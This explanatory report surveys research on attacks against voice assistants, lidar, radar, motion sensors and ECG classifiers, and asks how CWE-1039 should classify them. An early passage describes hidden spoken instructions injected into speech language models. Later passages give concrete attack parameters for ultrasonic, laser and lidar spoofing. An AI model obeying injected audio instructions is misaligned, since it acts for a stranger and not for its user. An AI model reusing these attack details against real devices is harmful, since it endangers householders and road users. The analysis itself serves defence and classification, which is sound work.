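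Speaker recognition makes a single yes-or-no decision, so Abdullah and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial examples might transfer between these systems more easily than between systems that produce transcripts. *Pushing the Practicality of Black-Box Audio Attacks against Speaker Recognition Models* reports success rates of 46% to 81% against open models that received audio files, and 48% to 58% over the air against smart devices including Apple's HomePod, Amazon Echo and Google Home. These are home devices rather than bank systems, and recognising the wrong household member may reveal only someone's calendar.

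A bank that blocks an account after three failed attempts would stop a query attack that needs thousands, but it would be less well protected against a prepared clip that works about half the time. To imitate a particular customer, however, an attacker generally needs some recording of that person's voice, and could replay it or use it to make a synthetic copy. An adversarial example is therefore most useful where the bank already detects replayed and synthetic voices. Success rates on smart speakers don't show whether the perturbation would also escape those detectors.

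Altered sound can carry an instruction to a speech language model as well as cause a wrong transcript. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes instructions hidden beneath a user's own speech and background sounds. In a test with 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, some methods produced an extra voice that people noticed but could not understand, for instance because it used a dialect. A model that follows such an instruction may have recognized every word correctly. Its error is treating a stranger's words as the user's request, much as if someone had shouted a command through an open window. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack closer to an ordinary adversarial example, which alters the sound to draw the model's attention to a hidden instruction. Stronger manipulation made this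 attack more effective but also easier for a detector to find.

### The record outside research

Vendors disagree about how serious these attacks are. *EvilHarmony* describes another attack that hides commands in ordinary audio. The researchers reported it to the affected companies. According to the paper, Google's reward programme for abuse-related flaws judged the attack high impact and paid $5,000, while Microsoft rated it low severity. Both ratings could be reasonable if the companies' assistants control different things, or if the two programmes apply different standards.

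There appears to be no public record of a criminal using an adversarial example against a voice product. The YouTube video and the radio broadcast in the CommanderSong study were the researchers' own tests. The lack of recorded attacks fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers prefer simple tricks. Ordinary computer-generated speech never failed in Chen and colleagues' comparison, and it takes no computing time or knowledge of machine learning. People nearby can notice it, but a burglar can play it when nobody is home.

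The absence of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because such an attack would leave few traces. An assistant's log might show only that it received the command "open my door" at a certain time, as if the owner had spoken. An investigator could not tell an adversarial song from a real command unless the company had kept the recording and someone listened to it. Still, if criminals regularly made money this way, the victims' losses would probably have exposed it. For now, such attacks are more likely to be rare than common and unnoticed.

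Better experiments could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would need to test current assistants on their normal settings, in homes with ordinary background noise, from the distances at which a television or a visitor's phone would be. They should count every play of every command, and record a success only when the device carries out the whole command. The people in the room should not know about the test, because people who have just been asked about strange noises listen differently from someone cooking dinner. Repeating the test every month with the same recordings would show how quickly updates make them useless.

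The most informative test would compare the adversarial clip with an ordinary spoken command, turned down or mixed with music until people noticed both equally often. If the adversarial clip opened the door much more often, the recogniser's errors would be adding to the risk, and an entry like CWE-1039 would describe the weakness. If both opened it equally often, most of the risk would come from the product accepting commands from any voice, and an entry about missing authentication would be more useful to its designer. Companies could add evidence about real use by keeping the audio of disputed purchases, unlocked doors and bank transfers, with the customer's consent, and checking it for perturbations.

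## Commands the recogniser hears correctly: attacks on the microphone

A voice assistant can open a door for a burglar even when its recogniser makes no mistake. Researchers have made microphones output clear recordings of commands that nobody in the room could hear, which the recognisers then transcribed correctly. These attacks are the best evidence for the sensor view, according to which the flaw is trusting a sensor's output. In a related attack, a smart speaker carries out commands played through its own loudspeaker, and its microphone also works correctly.

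### Speech carried on ultrasound

People can hear sounds up to about 20,000 hertz, and engineers design voice products for the same range. A filter behind the microphone removes higher frequencies, called ultrasound, before the converter measures the voltage. Even so, in *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) got 16 models of phone, computer, smart speaker and car to respond to speech sent as ultrasound. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) demonstrated the same principle on an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away.

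Both attacks exploit an imperfection in microphones and their amplifiers. Ideally, the output would be exactly proportional to the input, s. Real components add a little of the input's square, so the output is roughly

A·s + B·s².

Let m be the spoken command and f the frequency of an ultrasonic tone. The attacker makes the tone stronger and weaker in step with the speech, much as an AM radio station varies its radio wave. Three lines of algebra show what squaring does to this sound:

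s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft)

s² = ½(1 + m)² · [1 + cos(4πft)]

½(1 + m)² = ½ + m + ½m².

The second line uses the identity cos²x = ½(1 + cos 2x). The part of s² that contains cos(4πft) lies near twice the tone's frequency, so the filter removes it, along with the original ultrasound in A·s. That leaves B times the third line. In that line, m is the command at its normal pitch, the constant ½ carries no sound, and ½m² is a distortion at most half as strong as the command, provided m stays between −1 and 1.

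The filter does not help because the signal already contains the audible copy when it reaches the filter. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a 2,000-hertz tone carried on a 20,000-hertz tone. The transmitted sound contained only frequencies of 18,000, 20,000 and 22,000 hertz, but both types of microphone they tested also produced a signal at 2,000 hertz.

They then tested wake words (such as "Alexa") and commands separately, and counted a success only if the transcript matched the attacker's words completely. For the Echo, the command was "Open the back door". The greatest distances in an office varied widely:

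| Device | Wake word | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| Lenovo ThinkPad laptop | 8 cm | 58 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Failed |

The command failed only on the iPhone 6 Plus. Success also depended on background noise. In a quiet room, an Apple Watch recognised three English phrases on every attempt from 20 centimetres away. With simulated café noise it recognised "Turn on airplane mode" in 80% of attempts, and with street noise in 30%. The ultrasound was intense, at 125 decibels 10 centimetres from the loudspeaker, and a portable version of the equipment worked from no more than 27 centimetres away.

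The success of an ultrasonic command depends mainly on the microphone and its circuits. All the iPhones ran Siri, but the range for a command was 175 centimetres on one model and 4 centimetres on another. When Zhang and colleagues kept the phone the same and switched the recogniser from Siri to the voice search in Google's Chrome browser, the attack still worked at similar ultrasonic frequencies, although the range fell from 30 to 16 centimetres. Adversarial songs depend more on the particular recogniser, which is why the CommanderSong clips failed on DeepSpeech.

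### Speech carried on light

Light can also make a microphone output speech when there is no sound in the room. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the microphones of 17 voice-controlled products and varied its brightness in step with recorded speech. The microphones responded as if somebody had spoken.

Light seems to produce a signal in the microphone in two ways. It creates a current in the small chip that measures the membrane's movement, and the circuit processes this current as a signal from the membrane. When Sugawara and colleagues covered the chip with opaque resin, it stopped responding to light. Aiming the laser at the membrane still produced a signal, probably because the light made the membrane vibrate.

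The laser attack counted as successful at a given power and distance if a device recognised each of four commands, including "open the garage door", three times in a row. Devices with screens displayed the correct transcript, and account logs contained it for the others. At close range, the power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung phone. The US limit for consumer laser pointers is 5 milliwatts. At that power, the Google Home responded from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor available. It also responded to a laser in a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

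The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and precise aim, but the recogniser has only a small effect on whether the attack works. One smart display needed 1 milliwatt for the wake word "Alexa" and 6 milliwatts for "Hey Portal", with the same microphone. Every product tested had several microphones and obeyed a command that reached only one of them. Speech in a room would normally reach them all, so checking whether they agreed could have raised suspicion.

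The products also did little to check who was speaking. Smart speakers accepted commands from unfamiliar voices, including commands to unlock a door. One smart lock required a spoken PIN but allowed unlimited guesses, so Sugawara and colleagues' program could try every four-digit code in about 36 hours. Better microphones would have stopped the laser, but a burglar inside the house could still have spoken the guesses.

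### Near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers

The DolphinAttack tests used special ultrasonic loudspeakers, but Xia, Chen and Xu showed in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (2023) that a loudspeaker the victim already owns can be enough. Ordinary loudspeakers can usually produce sound up to about 22,000 hertz, and most adults hear little above 16,000. Speech sent by the DolphinAttack method occupies frequencies on both sides of the tone, so it needs a band about twice as wide as the gap between those limits. Xia and colleagues used only one side, which fits within the gap. The microphone's squared response then recovers the speech as before.

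An attacker can put an inaudible command in a video, website or app and does not have to be nearby. Xia and colleagues tested 17 devices. A command played by a separate device worked on 16, and one played by the target's own loudspeaker worked on ten. The range depended on the loudspeaker. A Samsung television could control an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres with at least 80% success, but an iPhone had to be within 5 centimetres. In simulated café noise, an attack between two phones 25 centimetres apart succeeded only 40% of the time.

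Self-attacks also have a time limit. An assistant mutes or lowers its own loudspeaker as little as 0.77 seconds after it detects its wake word, so that it can listen. That is enough time to play "open the door" but not a long text message.

The iPhone 6 Plus again resisted the attack. Xia and colleagues found that its microphone amplifier's output stayed nearly proportional to its input until the sound reached 115 decibels, while the iPhone X's began to distort at 73. The 6 Plus amplifies sound less, which also makes it worse at picking up quiet speech. A soft voice could not activate Siri on it from two metres, but could on an iPhone X from more than five. Xia and colleagues suggest that Apple may have increased the amplification in later models to pick up quiet speech better, which would also have made those phones easier to attack.

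Makers can also reduce the problem by covering the microphone chip with opaque resin. Sugawara and colleagues had seen some microphone suppliers do this, although it was uncommon in smart speakers. Ultrasonic attacks have continued to work on phones, however. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent ultrasound through solid material, which avoids the need for a clear path through the air, and activated the assistants on six smartphones with success rates above 89.8%.

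### A speaker that obeys itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, made an Amazon Echo Dot carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. They connected a phone or computer to it by Bluetooth and played ordinary computer-generated speech containing the wake word and a command. An attacker could also play the speech through a malicious radio service that the owner had opened on the device.

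The Echo lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, so it often missed the end of a long command. Esposito and colleagues found a second flaw that kept the volume up and, on average, doubled the recognition rate. Using this flaw, they switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen phone number in 11 of 15, and bought something in all five attempts. In tests in three homes, people in the same room always heard the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room could make them out. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would therefore have to wait until the residents were out, asleep or far enough away.

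This attack fits the sensor view less well than the others. The sound is audible, the microphone records it accurately, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. The product fails because it treats its own output as a request from its owner, although it should be able to identify what it is playing. Amazon rated the reported flaws medium severity and, as of November 2021, was working on fixes planned for December.

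### How the CVE records classify the attacks

Both attacks on Echo devices have CVE records. The record for Alexa versus Alexa, CVE-2022-25809, begins "Improper Neutralization of audio output". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and weakness types to CVE records. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), which tracks these changes, NVD assigned the record CWE-77, command injection, in March 2022. CWE-77 covers programs that build a command from outside input without neutralising special characters that change the command's meaning. The classification partly fits, because the wake word turns ordinary audio into an instruction much as a special character can turn text into a command. In August 2023, however, NVD changed the type to "NVD-CWE-Other", a placeholder for weaknesses outside the set of entries it uses.

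CVE-2023-33248 covers commands between 16,000 and 22,000 hertz on second- and third-generation Echo Dots. Xia and colleagues tested a first-generation Echo Dot, and the record also refers to another project, so it isn't solely a record of their work. GCVE's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), a copy of the original record, gives the weakness type as "n/a". OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023) shows that NVD used "NVD-CWE-noinfo", its label for cases with too little information to classify.

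So neither record has a specific CWE entry today, and neither history includes CWE-1039. This is only weak evidence about CWE-1039's scope, because NVD generally chooses from a shortened list of CWE entries that omits it. The description in NVD's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023) is more informative. It describes the problem as Alexa accepting commands at these frequencies, which are "essentially never spoken by authorized actors", and does not suggest that Alexa misunderstood the words.

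### Testing the wording of CWE-1039

MITRE's description requires an input that makes the mechanism detect "a different, incorrect concept". When Zhang and colleagues sent "Open the back door" to an Echo as ultrasound, the Echo transcribed it correctly. Judged by the words alone, the recogniser detected the correct concept, so the attack does not meet MITRE's condition. The same is true of the laser commands and Alexa versus Alexa.

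One argument for a broader reading is that an assistant that acts on the recording recognises the words and also treats the sound as a person speaking to it. Nobody was speaking, so "a person is giving a command" is an incorrect concept. MITRE's note on where the entry belongs gives this argument some support, since it mentions "recognition of input as an incorrect type" as a possibly better fit. Ultrasound or laser light that a product accepts as speech could fit that phrase.

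The reply is strongest when a product has a component that identifies the speaker. Sugawara and colleagues trained the assistants on four phones and tablets to recognise a particular woman's voice. For each device, they found a synthetic voice, from a set of 18, whose wake word the assistant accepted as hers. That is a misrecognition whether the voice arrives by laser or loudspeaker. If the attacker had played a genuine recording of the woman, the assistant would have identified her voice correctly but failed to check that she was present.

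Without such a component, the reply covers too much. A login page that accepts a stolen password also treats a thief as the account's owner, but security practitioners do not call that a recognition error. If "a legitimate user is addressing me" counted as a recognised concept in every product that acts on input, CWE-1039 would cover most authentication failures. It would also cover the attack in Alexa versus Alexa and a stranger shouting commands through a window.

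The disagreement depends partly on whether the transcript is compared with the sound in the room or with the recording. Someone in the room hears nothing during an ultrasonic attack, so by that standard the product as a whole has detected speech where there was none. Someone who plays back the recording hears a spoken command about the back door. MITRE's description refers to a mechanism that recognises "complex data inputs", and the recogniser's input is the recording, so the more natural reading is that the transcript is correct.

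The recording may, however, contain traces of the attack. Zhang and colleagues found differences between real and ultrasonic speech at frequencies from 500 to 1,000 hertz, and a simple classifier told the two apart in all 14 of their test samples. A developer could add such a check, and an attack designed to fool it would then be an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. But a product without one lacks a safeguard, which is a different weakness from a recogniser that gives a wrong answer.

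### When both faults occur together

An attacker could also use an inaudible signal to cause a misrecognition. Suppose the owner says "lock the front door" while the attacker plays ultrasound, which the microphone turns into a faint perturbation in the recording. The recogniser outputs "unlock the front door", although a person who played the recording would still hear "lock".

Liu and colleagues do something similar as a defence. Their ultrasonic perturbation blocks inaudible commands with a success rate above 98% and leaves normal speech unaffected. They list the work under "universal adversarial perturbation", meaning a single perturbation that works on many inputs. Random ultrasound of the same strength would be a useful control. If it blocked the commands equally well, the defence would be ordinary jamming and would depend little on the recogniser's particular errors.

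Esposito and colleagues also used Chen and colleagues' published tools to make adversarial songs, which they played through the Echo's own loudspeaker. In the best case, 16% of clips based on one song woke the device, and 2% got it to carry out the full command. When replayed, the clips that had worked succeeded only about 15% of the time. Ordinary speech worked 99% of the time with the Echo in the most favourable position and its volume kept up. Using adversarial songs would therefore make the attack harder to notice but much less reliable.

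The songs work only if the recogniser mishears the music and the Echo accepts its own output as a request. Fixing either fault would stop this attack, but if only the recogniser were fixed, the Echo would still accept ordinary spoken commands from its own loudspeaker. CWE uses the term "composite" for weaknesses that create a vulnerability only when they occur together. An analyst limited to a single entry would leave out a fault that the maker needs to fix.

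### A rule for separating the faults

A workable rule has to specify where in the product an analyst judges the recogniser. The best place is its input, the recording exactly as the recogniser received it. A person writes down the words in that recording, and the analyst compares them with the recogniser's transcript. To test the microphone, the analyst separately compares the recording with what was audible in the room.

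| Attack | Does the transcript match what a person hears in the recording? | Does the recording match what was audible in the room? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial song from a loudspeaker | No | Yes | Recogniser |
| Command sent by ultrasound or laser | Yes | No | Microphone |
| Ordinary speech from the Echo's own loudspeaker | Yes | Yes | No check on the source |
| Ultrasonic perturbation added to real speech | No | No | Recogniser and microphone |

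A product with any of these faults may also fail to check where a command came from, as the smart speakers in the laser tests did. CWE-346 already covers products that fail to verify the source of data, and it suits Alexa versus Alexa better than CWE-1039 does.

The rule also needs conditions for the listening test. The listener must not know the attacker's command in advance. The recording must come from the product itself, since another recorder in the room might not respond to the laser or ultrasound. If the product also identifies speakers, the listener must write down the words and also compare the voice with the owner's.

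MITRE could add a sentence to CWE-1039 to clarify that the entry applies when the mechanism's answer is wrong for the data it received, but not merely because that data came from an illegitimate source.

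## Do other sensors show the same flaw?

MITRE's examples of complex input are images and audio, but products also recognise things from laser reflections, radio echoes, movement and heart signals. If attackers can mislead these products in the same way, the list of examples is too short. A person can check a transcript by listening to the recording but can't check laser reflections that way, so for some sensors the correct answer must come from another source.

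### False obstacles for a lidar

A lidar fires short pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 67 nanoseconds has travelled about 20 metres, to an object 10 metres away and back. The lidar repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. In a self-driving car, a neural network classifies groups of points as vehicles, pedestrians or other obstacles.

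An attacker can carry out signal injection on a lidar by shining a second laser into it. The attacker uses a light detector to pick up the lidar's own pulses and, if their timing is regular, can calculate when to fire so that a false reflection appears at a chosen distance. People nearby cannot see the laser because its light is infrared.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect a nonexistent obstacle about five metres ahead. They first used an existing injection method to try several shapes, including a wall, but Apollo never detected an obstacle. Their laser could place points only within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, which at five metres spans about 70 centimetres, less than half the width of a car.

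They then searched for an arrangement of points that the laser could produce and the network would misread. Apollo divides the area around the car into 512 × 512 cells and calculates eight features for each, such as the number of points and the height of the highest one. From these features, the network estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. An ordinary optimiser found a working arrangement in only 30% of cases, because it often got stuck on a poor solution. Combining it with wider sampling of positions raised the rate to about 75%. Cao and colleagues knew the network's parameters. They tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the false obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another from leaving a junction.

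This attack needed a fault in the lidar and another in the network. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) traces the network's fault to occlusion, where one object hides another. A partly hidden car returns only a few points, so a detector has to accept sparse groups of points as cars. But the detectors tested did not check whether anything was hiding the rest of the car. An attack that exploited this oversight, without knowledge of the models' parameters, succeeded about 80% of the time. A check based on occlusion reduced that to 5.5%. Such a check can expose a false detection without a human judge, because laser pulses cannot pass through a solid car to the road behind it.

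An attacker with better equipment doesn't need to exploit the network's flaw. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) improved the laser's optics and electronics until they could inject more than 6,000 points, compared with about 200 in earlier work, which was enough to draw the shape of a car or a person. A detector that reports a car when it receives a complete car shape is working properly, so only the sensor is at fault. Both this attack and one that exploits the network's flaw may make the victim's car brake for nothing, so an investigator would need the point cloud to tell them apart.

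Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars and found that they could inject a chosen pattern into only one, the Velodyne VLP-16, which almost all earlier studies had used. Several newer lidars fire at slightly random times, which makes it harder for an attacker to time a false pulse. An error of 100 nanoseconds moves the false point 15 metres. Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in a recognisable pattern, probably with a particular interval between two pulses, and discard reflections that lack it.

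### Making real objects disappear

Hiding an object from a lidar takes less precision than adding one. Sato and colleagues developed a high-frequency attack in which the attacker's laser fires much more often than the lidar does. Nearly every measurement then includes a false reflection, and the points from real objects scatter to random distances. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars. Randomizing the lidar's timing did not prevent the attack, but fingerprinting greatly reduced its effect.

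The same group largely overcame fingerprinting in 2025. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues fired false pulses more than 25 times as often, which made it more likely that two of them would match the secret interval by chance. They used their knowledge of the lidar's scan to time pauses that kept the laser from overheating. On three commercial lidars, the attack removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

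Sato and colleagues also built a system that could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Their earlier high-frequency attack hid objects from the car's lidar at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. In a separate test, run at 5 km/h at night on a private road, a vehicle controlled by the driving software Autoware failed to detect a mock car and hit it. Together, the two results make it plausible that the attack could crash a self-driving car at full speed, though the researchers haven't shown such a crash.

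A better recogniser could not have found the hidden car. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the point cloud after a jamming attack is close to random noise, and the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The paper therefore proposes repairing the point cloud using the full waveform of the returning light. Software may still be able to tell that something is wrong, because jamming usually changes the density of points abruptly (*Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, 2026). It should then report the data as unreadable. A product that treats the noise as an empty road has failed to handle a bad input, and CWE-1039's phrase "detect or handle" could arguably cover that failure.

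An attacker can attack a lidar without using a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used electromagnetic interference to add and remove points on commercial lidars, and to switch a lidar off. They tested five lidar models.

Some lidar attacks don't involve object recognition. They target a self-driving car's estimate of its own position, which it can work out by matching the current point cloud to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes false points that pushed a moving vehicle off its planned path. The margin between a car and the lane markings is typically less than a metre. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier versions had failed because there were many landmarks. These attacks produce a wrong position, which is hard to describe as an "incorrect concept". If MITRE only added lidar to the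 examples in CWE-1039, readers might conclude that the entry covers these attacks too.

### One object that misleads two sensors

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with a lidar, a design called sensor fusion. Designers often assume that an attacker cannot mislead both at once. A sticker changes an object's colour, which barely affects the lidar. Researchers had used lasers to mislead lidar-based detectors but not camera-based ones.

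Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed an object's shape, which affects both sensors. They began with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of its surface. In simplified form, the search was

minimise D(C(v), L(v)) + λ · ‖v − v₀‖,

where v is the set of corner positions and v₀ the original set. C(v) and L(v) are the simulated camera image and lidar points, and D is the system's confidence that an obstacle is present. The constant λ sets how strongly the search keeps the object close to its original shape.

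In tests on 100 recorded road scenes, the altered objects escaped detection more than 91% of the time. Objects made for one fusion system also worked on another about 75% of the time. A 3D-printed object escaped detection by a real lidar on a vehicle in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the attack succeeded 85% to 90% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attack required full knowledge of the fusion system.

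In this attack both sensors measured a real object correctly, so the fault lies with the recogniser. A catalogue sorted by sensor would list this single fault twice. A person looking at the road can recognise the cone, which looked slightly worn or broken. A user study found that it would not stand out from the driver's seat.

### Radar, with and without a learned model

A car radar sends out chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from a car 30 metres ahead returns 200 nanoseconds later. If the frequency rises by 50 megahertz every microsecond, the outgoing signal is by then 10 megahertz higher than the echo. The radar measures this difference, f, and calculates the distance as

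d = c · f / (2S),

where c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the frequency rises. Small changes from one chirp to the next give the object's speed.

The radar then has a grid of distances and speeds, with a signal strength P in each cell. A common method reports an object wherever

P > α · (average strength of the surrounding cells),

with α chosen to keep false alarms rare. Another program groups neighbouring detections into objects. Engineers write both steps by hand, and neither learns from examples.

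In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) attacked this kind of radar without knowing its settings in advance. Their equipment used six frames (bursts of chirps) to estimate the settings and predict when the next frame would start. A timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves a false object by 3 metres. To add a false car, they sent delayed copies of the radar's chirps. In 90% of attempts, the false object was within 1.09 metres and 0.12 metres per second of the intended distance and speed.

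To hide a real car, Hunt and colleagues sent chirps with almost the same slope as the radar's, which spread energy over the cells around the car's echo. Suppose the detection threshold is α times the average strength of the surrounding cells, with α set to 10. If those cells average 5 and the echo has strength 100, the threshold is 50 and the radar reports the car. If the attacker adds 10 to every cell in the area, the threshold rises to 150 but the echo rises only to about 110, so the radar no longer reports the car. They could also make a car seem to move by hiding it and adding a false one elsewhere.

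The false car is a sensor problem, because the radar receives almost the same signal that a real car would produce. The hidden car is harder to classify. Its echo still reaches the radar and stands out from its surroundings, but the detection rule misses it. The attacker has therefore constructed an input that makes a hand-written recogniser give a wrong answer, which counts against the algorithm view's focus on learning. A radar engineer might reasonably call this jamming, since any detector fails if the interference is strong enough. One test would be to send the same energy as random noise. If the radar still detected the car, the attack would depend on the particular detection rule.

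A 2025 survey, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, describes other attacks on car radars. One, mmSpoof, uses a device that alters the radar's signal and reflects it back. It worked on commercial radars from more than 100 metres away. Other attackers place reflective or absorbent objects in the scene, much as someone might put stickers on a road sign.

Learned classifiers of radio modulation would make a cleaner comparison with speech recognition. Modulation is the way a radio signal carries its data, and a neural network can identify the type an unknown transmitter uses. An attacker could add a weak signal that changes the network's answer but still lets the intended receiver decode the message. The transmitter's settings determine the correct answer, so it can be checked even though no person could judge it by eye or ear.

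### Sound that moves a sensor

Phones and fitness trackers measure movement with an accelerometer, the sensor that sound can shake in Fu and Xu's example. If acceleration moves its internal mass m by a distance d against springs of stiffness k, the chip reports a = −kd/m. A tone shakes the mass most at its resonant frequency, the pitch at which it vibrates most easily. The signal is then

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A · cos(2πFt + φ),

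where s(t) is the true acceleration and the second term comes from a tone of frequency F.

In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues traced the false readings to two parts of the circuit, the filter and the amplifier. If the filter lets some of the tone through, the converter records it as a false, slower vibration. If the amplifier cuts off one side of a strong vibration more than the other, the average shifts and the chip reports a steady acceleration. Of the 20 accelerometer models they tested, 75% had the first problem and 65% had the second.

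They used a $5 loudspeaker to add 3,000 steps an hour to a Fitbit's count. They also played a music file from a phone's own loudspeaker to control a toy car, through an app that steered the car by the phone's movement. The step counter is a simple recogniser, but the rhythm it received resembled walking. The toy car's app needed no recogniser. In both cases the right answer is easy to find, because anyone can see whether the device is moving. Tu, Lin and colleagues write in *Injected and Delivered* that few such attacks effectively controlled sensors inside real systems, partly because converters' sampling rates drift.

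Sound can also lead to a wrong answer from an image recogniser. Many cameras have a stabiliser, which measures shaking with motion sensors and shifts the lens or processes the image to compensate. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to make a stabiliser correct for movement that had not happened, which blurred the picture. If the sensor reports a false acceleration a during an exposure of T seconds, the image of an object at distance u smears by

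L = (f/u) · ½aT²,

where f is the focal length of the lens. The attacker looks for a blur that misleads the object detector, using only the detector's answers and confidence scores.

Ji and colleagues tested the attack on a Samsung phone in a moving car, with the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away. They used the phone in place of a car's camera and ran the detector on a separate computer. They hid a chosen person or car in 98.3% of frames, created a chosen object in 43.7%, and changed one object into another in 43.1%. The rates for creating and changing objects varied greatly from scene to scene; a car became a bus in 81.4% of frames, but a traffic light became a person in only 15%.

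The attack always exploits the motion sensor, but how much the detector contributes to the failure varies. Missing a car is a reasonable mistake if the picture is so blurred that a person could not find the car either. If the detector reports a bus in a blurred picture of an empty street, the detector is also at fault. Ji and colleagues describe the vulnerability as a combination of hardware and learned model, which fits the bus example better than the car example.

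A recent follow-up, *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026), tested a webcam without a stabiliser. The researchers showed it 100 pictures on a monitor while playing low tones. The detection rate of YOLO11, a current object detector, fell by nearly 10% at 20–30 hertz and 155–180 hertz. They argue that low tones could work from further away than ultrasound, but they fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the experiment did not test distance. They also did not choose the tones to produce a particular wrong answer, and a rough road might shake a camera just as badly. The result is therefore better evidence of poor robustness than of a practical attack.

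### Heart signals that doctors read as a plot

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that the heart produces at the skin. Some smartwatches can now take one, and a neural network can classify the heart rhythm from it. If the network misses atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the patient may go untreated.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that had won a public competition for classifying electrocardiograms. They first used the standard method for attacking image classifiers, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. This gave the altered traces square edges that no heart produces, and specialists distinguished the altered traces from the originals 95% of the time.

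Han and colleagues therefore built smoothing into the attack. Write θ for a list of changes and K₁ to K₅ for five sets of bell-shaped weights, which cover between 5 and 19 neighbouring samples. The altered trace is

x′ = x + ⅕ · (θ ∗ K₁ + … + θ ∗ K₅),

where ∗ replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. For example, the changes +10, −10, +10 average to about +3. Smoothing a finished perturbation could therefore undo its effect, so the search adjusted θ with the smoothing already included.

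The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with their originals. On average, they judged that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same type of rhythm. They could tell which trace was altered only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The examples were also less fragile than many in speech. Adding random noise and smoothing again still left working adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings that the attack had changed.

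In this experiment the attacker altered stored data, so the sensor was not at fault. Ono and colleagues (2021) tried a physical attack in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, using a signal generator to add adversarial heartbeats to the sensor's readings. That attack exploits both the sensor and the network.

*Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram*, a review of the field, describes adversarial noise as a continuing security concern. It also notes that hospitals typically keep ECG reports on paper or as PDF files, so one classifier may receive a heartbeat as a picture and another as a list of voltages. If CWE-1039 covered only images and audio, it would include the first classifier and exclude the second, even though both interpret the same heartbeat.

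### The right answer when nobody can sense the signal

People can't sense the voltages in an ECG directly, but specialists can read them as a plot, which gives analysts a human standard. A plot of lidar points can serve a similar purpose, although few people have practice reading one. For radar signals and sparse point clouds, analysts often need to test instead whether the scene the recogniser reports could have produced the data it received. A detector that reports a car from a complete car shape in a point cloud is right about its input, because a real car could produce that shape. If it reports a car from a few points with the road visible through them, it is wrong, because a solid car would hide the road behind it.

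This test extends the rule for sorting microphone attacks to sensors that have no human equivalent. Unlike a listening test, it relies on a model of the physics, which may be wrong. The second question in that rule, whether the sensor's data match its surroundings, is usually easier to answer, since an investigator can inspect the road or watch the device.

| Attack | Where the fault lies | What supplies the right answer |
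|---|---|---|
| Sparse false obstacle in lidar data | Sensor and learned model | Physics, as a solid object blocks laser pulses |
| Complete false car in lidar data | Sensor | Inspection of the road |
| Real car hidden from a lidar | Sensor | Inspection of the road, since the point cloud no longer shows the car |
| Altered cone in front of a camera and lidar | Learned model | A person looking at the cone |
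| False car in radar data | Sensor | Inspection of the road |
| Real car hidden from a radar | Hand-written detection rule, and perhaps the sensor | The echo, which is still in the signal |
| False steps on a fitness tracker | Sensor | A person watching the tracker |
| False bus in a blurred picture | Sensor and learned model | A person looking at the picture |
| Altered ECG file | Learned model | Specialists reading the plot |

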